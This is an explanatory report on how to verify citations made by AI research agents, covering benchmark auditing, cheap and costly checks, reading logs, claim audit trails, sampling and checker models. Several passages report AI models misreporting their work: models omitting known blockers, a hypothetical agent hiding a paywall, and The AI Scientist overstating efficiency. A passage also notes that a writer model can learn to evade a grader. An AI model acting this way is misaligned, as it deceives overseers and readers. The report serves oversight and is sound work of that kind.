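1. Experts label the claims, which gives a first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, the challenger, judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares the two sides and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
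4. The researchers score the challenger against the updated labels.

They ran three rounds with the students as auditors. The later challengers used DeepFact-Eval, a verifier that the researchers had built.

| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims labelled correctly (%) | Claims needing expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8 | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4 | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 247 |
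| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9 | 182 |

When the students and the challenger disagreed, the students usually changed their minds if the challenger was right and kept their answers if it was wrong. In the first round, they had been wrong and the challenger right about 40 hidden claims, and they changed their minds on 32. They had been right and the challenger wrong about 23, and it misled them on four (2.8% of all the hidden claims). The combined result was 80.4%, compared with 72.7% for the challenger alone. The study had no group that reviewed its answers without a model's help, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

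The students and the challenger were both wrong about another 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them. Only disagreements go to the auditor, so a mistake that both sides share stays in the benchmark until a different challenger exposes it.

The main objection to revisable labels is that they may drift towards the models that keep challenging them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, while the best earlier system scored 69.1%. But both versions had challenged labels, and the students had revised labels after reading their arguments, so part of that lead may come from labels that DeepFact-Eval influenced.

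Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets that it had no part in labelling. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After reviewing the disagreements, they estimated its true accuracy at about 94.7%. The review covered only the claims where DeepFact-Eval and the dataset differed, so it could only raise the score, and any claim that both had wrong still counted as correct.

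The researchers acknowledge the risk of drift. They plan to rely mainly on model auditors in future and to bring experts back once changes exceed 5% of the benchmark's verdicts. The hidden claims partly guard against drift because their answers are fixed. But most of them contain planted errors, and the score on those errors could stay high while labels on naturally disputed claims drifted.

About a month after the last round, the students repeated 92.7% of their earlier verdicts on the ordinary claims. They could still see the models' verdicts and reasons, so this measures how consistent the students were, not how independently they judged. A better test would be to have specialists who had never read the models' arguments judge a sample of the revised claims.

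## How oversight can check fidelity

Software can find some citation faults in seconds, while others take a person hours of reading to find. It makes sense to run the quick checks on every citation and save the reading time for the faults those checks can't find.

### Seven checks, from cheap to costly

| Check | Who or what can do it | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Software that opens the link or searches a database | Invented references | Real sources that lack the claim |
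| It is the work named | Software that compares titles, authors, years and identifiers | Garbled references, links to the wrong paper | Misreporting of the right paper |
| The agent opened it | Software that compares citations with a log of page requests | Pages cited from a title or a search snippet | Pages that the agent opened but ignored |
| Quotations match its text | Software that searches a stored copy | Invented or altered quotations | False paraphrases, quotations out of context |
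| A passage supports the claim | A model or a person who reads the page | Misattribution, conflation, invented details | Limits stated elsewhere in the source |
| Qualifications survive | A person, or a model with the whole source | Overgeneralised findings, missing time limits | Findings that the report never mentions |
| The report includes contrary evidence | A person or a second agent that searches afresh | Selective quotation, one-sided reports | Evidence that neither search finds |

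The first four checks only compare records or strings of text, so they take very few resources to run on a whole report. Anything they flag still needs to be checked again, because they can raise false alarms. A real paper can look invented when a database rejects a request, as happened in Jeong's audit, and a program that matches quotations can fail to match an accurate one because of line breaks or a translated source. The quotation check should be run after the last edit.

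Reviewers need to check separately whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim keeps the source's qualifications. A verifier that finds the 12-week result in Trial A may well accept the sentence "Velorane lowered systolic pressure by 6.1 mmHg more than placebo", even though it omits the age range, the time limit and the confidence interval. To find such omissions, the reviewer has to ask whom the researchers studied, for how long, compared with what, and how sure they were, and then look for each answer in the report.

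A citation that passes one check can still fail the next. The Delaware brief cited *Perconti*, a real case, under its correct name. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks, so a quotation check had nothing to compare. Someone had to read the opinion to find that it didn't contain the idea the brief attributed to it.

### What a rule against invented references leaves undone

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, now penalises authors who don't check what an AI tool wrote for them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026. He did so in a thread on X instead of on a formal page, according to Aaron Tay, a university librarian, but he also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

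Authors face a one-year ban from arXiv if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. The examples 404 Media quotes are invented references and leftover model comments, such as an offer to make changes. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's paper before arXiv will. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describing much the same threshold.

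The policy also makes authors responsible for incorrect references and misleading content. But citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support will rarely trigger the ban, because people make that mistake without AI. In the pooled studies of medical journals, 8% of quotations had a major error, and those articles appeared in 2022 or earlier. A misreported source therefore can't prove that an author failed to check a model's work. The high threshold is reasonable for such a severe penalty, but it means someone else has to catch most misreporting.

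An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the reference list, but a list without one may also be unchecked, especially if the author used an agent that searches for real papers. In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, about 34 of 4,863 had identifiers that didn't exist, while about 740 led to real papers that the judge rated as not supporting the claim. Even a perfect check that each reference exists would have missed those 740.

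Research integrity experts welcomed the narrow rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Peer review doesn't reliably catch invented references. Rasheed and colleagues cite a news report from January 2026 that found more than 100 of them in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

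### Do such rules move the errors elsewhere?

Authors and agents may respond to existence checks by citing real sources that don't support their claims. None of the audits and experiments discussed so far measured whether this happens, and something else could easily be mistaken for it.

Suppose a set of papers has 1,000 citations, of which 50 are invented and 100 lead to real sources that don't support the claim. If authors respond to a new rule by deleting the 50 sentences with invented references, the share of errors that involve real sources rises from two-thirds to 100%, but their number stays at 100. If authors instead keep those sentences and find a real paper to cite for each, and 30 of those papers don't support the sentence, the number rises to 130. Only the second response is displacement, in which unsupported citations to real sources replace invented ones, so researchers have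 to count errors instead of comparing their shares.

Lawyers have done something similar in a few court cases. After opponents exposed the false quotations in the Delaware brief, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the unsupported statements. The lawyers in *Couvrette* removed fake cases but kept the law they had attributed to those cases. These examples show that displacement can happen, but not how common it is.

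In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could run one agent on the same questions with and without a filter that rejects nonexistent sources. Reviewers who don't know which reports went through the filter would then check whether each cited source supports the claim it is cited for.

The possible damage looks small for agents that search, because they invent few references. If every nonexistent citation in Jeong's audit had instead been to a real source that didn't support the claim, the share of unsupportive citations would have risen only from 15.9% to about 16.5%. The worry is more serious for a chatbot that writes references from memory, because it invents many more.

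### Few readers open the links

Publishers can't leave the checking to readers, because few readers open the citations. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

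The 1% may be somewhat too low. Pew Research Center looked only at the next page a person visited and at the first three sources in each summary. It also reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, and some had probably changed by then. But even if the true figure were several times higher, people would still not open a cited page in the great majority of visits. The gap between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence about the effect of summaries, because Google shows them more often for longer searches and questions, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary.

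Citations can make an answer more convincing to people who never check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either the top Google results for the text of the answer or random links taken from other participants' questions.

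People trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Even the relevant links were, in effect, post-rationalised, because they came from a search made after the chatbot had written its answer. The researchers didn't test whether the linked pages supported the answer.

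Participants checked the citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, was enough to count as a check. Readers may spot a link to an unrelated site this way, but they can't tell from the address whether a page on the right subject contains the claim.

When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. This difference could be due to chance, and participants checked too few answers to show that checking removes the whole benefit of a random citation. Participants also trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, but some may have checked because they already had doubts.

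The participants were paid volunteers in March 2024, and nothing important depended on their answers. People with more at stake, such as someone choosing a drug for a parent, would probably check more. Still, a publisher or company that uses research agents can't assume that readers will find the errors, so it needs to assign someone to check for them before the report goes out.

### Citations that point to a passage

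A reviewer who gets only a link to a 30-page paper has to find the relevant sentence. Anthropic's Citations feature shortens the search by pointing to particular sentences. Software can then display the original wording next to the claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the model to copy it accurately.

A passage-level citation can still be wrong, because the model chooses which sentences to cite. For example, a report might state that velorane lowers blood pressure in adults and cite the 12-week sentence in Trial A. That sentence exists and is on the right subject, but the claim leaves out "At 12 weeks". A reviewer can spot the omission in seconds when the sentence appears beside the claim, but might never reach the sentence from a link to the whole paper.

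Showing only the sentence the agent chose can also hide a problem. The one-year result comes immediately after the 12-week result, but a reviewer who sees only the 12-week result has no reason to suspect that the other exists. Displaying a few sentences on either side would help in this case, but not when a limitation appears several pages away. Passage-level citations therefore make it much easier to check whether a source supports a claim, but they are less helpful for finding omitted qualifications and don't help with sources that the report never cites.

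### Stored copies and reading logs

Web pages change, so a system should keep a dated copy of each page it reads, ideally both the complete page and the text that reached the model. If a result is in the page but not in the model's text, the fetching tool cut it off, and the developer can raise the size limit. If the result is in both and the model still ignored or misreported it, a higher limit won't help. A system with several agents should also keep dated copies of the notes they pass to each other.

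A reading log records the time and address of every page request, whether the request succeeded and how much text came back. The software that runs the agent's tools should write this log, because an agent's own account of its work may leave out what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, these two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception" and is quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) as saying that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions but did not end them.

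Suppose a paywall blocks a research agent from opening the report of Trial A, so the agent writes about the trial from a press release, cites the trial report and never mentions the paywall. The finished report looks normal, but the log shows a failed request for a page that the report cites. Software can flag this mismatch without understanding the text of either. OpenAI already tests for a similar problem. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a "Broken Search Tool" test under deceptive interactions with users.

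A log of prompts and page requests would also have shown whether the AI tool in the Ars Technica case ever received Shambaugh's post.

Logs can't show that the agent used what it opened, so they can't expose a post-rationalised citation to a page that it did open.

### An audit trail for each claim

Rasheed and colleagues argue that a list of an agent's actions is not enough for oversight. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, it set out to make training more efficient. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but it claimed improved efficiency in its paper because accuracy had risen. The logs recorded what had run, but independent evaluators still spent hours working out how the system had got from those results to that claim.

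The researchers want agents to keep a separate trail for each claim. It would hold the source's address, the excerpt the agent used and the time of retrieval, followed by the reasoning steps that led from the excerpt to the claim. Each link in the trail would also have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". The paper proposes four measures based on these trails:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete trail back to a source.
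- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim, given its trail and sources.

Suppose a press release says that velorane's effect lasts a year, while Trial A found no evidence that it does. A report makes three claims. The first correctly cites Trial A for the 12-week result. The second, that the effect lasts a year, cites both the press release and Trial A. The third, that doctors often prescribe velorane, has no citation. Two of the three claims cite a source, so coverage is 67%. Two of the three citations support their claim, so soundness is also 67%. The report doesn't mention the one conflict between its sources, so contradiction transparency is zero.

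Coverage and soundness closely resemble citation recall and precision. Unlike those measures, contradiction transparency penalises a report for hiding a disagreement that the agent found. But to calculate the share of conflicts that a report discloses, somebody first has to find all the conflicts among its sources, which may take longer than checking its claims.

The proposal also has the same faults as the verifiers it relies on. In the paper's worked example, soundness depends on a score from a model that judges whether one text implies another. One such model, DeBERTa-NLI, was far too strict in tests by Goo and colleagues. The agent would presumably write the reasoning steps, so a trail could be a tidy explanation it produced after choosing its answer. The excerpts are easier to trust because a reviewer can compare them with the page.

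Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its claims takes much less effort than producing them. Almost no agent could meet this definition if we took it literally, because an agent may write a report with 200 claims in minutes, while a person who spends five minutes checking each claim needs nearly 17 hours. It is fairer to compare the checking time with the time an expert would need to do the research from scratch, as Rasheed and colleagues do for The AI Scientist.

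The paper also proposes running the checks while the agent writes, so that an unsupported claim triggers another search, a revision or a question to a person before other claims depend on it. The experiment in which checks after every handoff removed most planted errors gives this idea some support, but the full proposal is untested. The paper's only comparison is an illustration in which an opaque system scores between 0 and 0.33 on the first three measures and a transparent one scores 1.0 on all three.

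### How many claims to check

If 95% of the claims in a 200-claim report are faithful to their sources, the report has 10 errors. A reviewer with time to check only 60 claims should pick them at random from the whole report rather than check the first 60, because errors in model summaries tend to appear late in the text.

Finding no errors in those 60 claims is less reassuring than it sounds. If 5% of a very large set of claims were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still contain no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The highest error rate that a clean sample can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

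1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

A sample of 60 covers nearly a third of a 200-claim report, which tightens the limit a little. The report could still contain eight errors, or 4%.

A random sample is good at showing that a report is bad, but it may easily miss a single serious error:

| Errors among 200 claims | Chance that a random 60 include at least one (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 |
| 5 | 84 |
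| 10 | 97 |

The reviewer would have to check 155 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two errors. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer misses 30% of them, finding no errors in a sample of 60 claims from a very large set is compatible with an error rate of up to 7%, instead of up to 4.9%.

### Checking the claims that matter most

Some errors do more harm than others, so reviewers can check every claim that the main conclusion or a decision depends on, and a random sample of the rest. A false statement that velorane's benefit lasts might change what the woman with the 74-year-old mother asks the doctor to prescribe, while a wrong launch date would do her no harm.

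Suppose 20 of the 200 claims matter this much. Checking all 20, plus 40 of the other 180, takes the same 60 checks as before. The chance of checking each important claim rises from 30% to 100%, while the chance for each minor claim falls from 30% to 22%.

The reviewer then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. If four of the 20 important claims and one of the 40 sampled minor claims are wrong, the raw rate is 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3%. But one error in 40 suggests about 4.5 errors among all 180 minor claims, so the estimate for the whole report is (4 + 4.5) ÷ 200, or 4.3%. The lower figure isn't reassuring, because one in five of the important claims is wrong.

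Someone other than the agent should choose the important claims, preferably a person who knows what the report is for. They only need to ask whether the decision would change if a claim were false. A reviewer who finds an error should also check other claims from the same source, because if the fetching tool cut the page short, they may all be wrong.

### Using a second model as the checker

A second model can check every claim more cheaply than a person could. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. A checker that reads a 10,000-token page for each of 200 claims, and uses 1,000 tokens per claim to reason and reply, would use 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. That would cost $24 with Astra or $6 with Sol.

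The cost is a small problem compared with the errors the two models share. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and 10 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the 190 good claims produces 27 flags. A person who reviews those flags can fix eight errors, but the two that the checker missed remain.

Now suppose the writer's errors came from confusing passages that also confuse the checker. If the checker catches only four of the 10 errors, it produces 23 flags and misses six errors. The reviewer can't tell from the number of flags which situation applies. The remedy is for a person to check a random sample of the claims the checker accepted, since those include the errors it shares with the writer.

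Developers can make the checker more independent by using another company's model and giving it the claim and the complete stored page, but not the writer's notes or reasoning. This should keep it from repeating mistakes in the notes. The two models may still misread the same phrase if they were trained on similar text. Developers should also avoid using the oversight checker as a grader in training, since the experiment with weak graders suggests that the writer would learn to make errors that the checker misses.

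Despite these weaknesses, a second model is worth using for most long reports, because people rarely read all 200 sources and more often read none.

### When every claim passes

This short report would pass any check on its individual claims: "Trial A randomly assigned 412 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure to velorane or placebo. At 12 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen by 6.1 mmHg more with velorane (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.2)." Both sentences are accurate and keep their qualifications. But the woman asking about her mother wouldn't learn that the trial found no evidence of a lasting benefit, or that more people over 70 had falls while taking velorane than while taking placebo.

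Contradiction transparency wouldn't expose the omissions either, because there is no conflict between the sources for the report to disclose. A benefit at 12 weeks is compatible with no clear benefit at one year, and a trial about falls doesn't contradict a trial about blood pressure.

To find missing facts, the reviewer has to start outside the report, for example with the cited sources. A model that hasn't seen the report can list each important source's main findings and limitations, and the reviewer can then check whether the report includes them. This would expose the missing one-year result.

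Checking can also start from the reading log, which lists pages that the agent opened but didn't cite. If Trial B is among them, the agent had the evidence about falls and left it out. If not, the search was at fault.

A second agent can run a fresh search to find sources the first agent never opened. Its question should suggest the opposite answer, such as "What harms has velorane caused in older adults?", because agents tend to favour the side that the question suggests. Any important source that appears only in the second search is worth reading.

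A report on 40 sources has to leave out most of what they contain, so many omissions are harmless. The reviewer needs to decide which ones would change the reader's conclusion. It helps to list what would matter before reading the report, so that the report's selection of facts can't influence the list. For a 74-year-old, the list would include side effects and evidence from people over 70, and a report based only on Trial A has neither.
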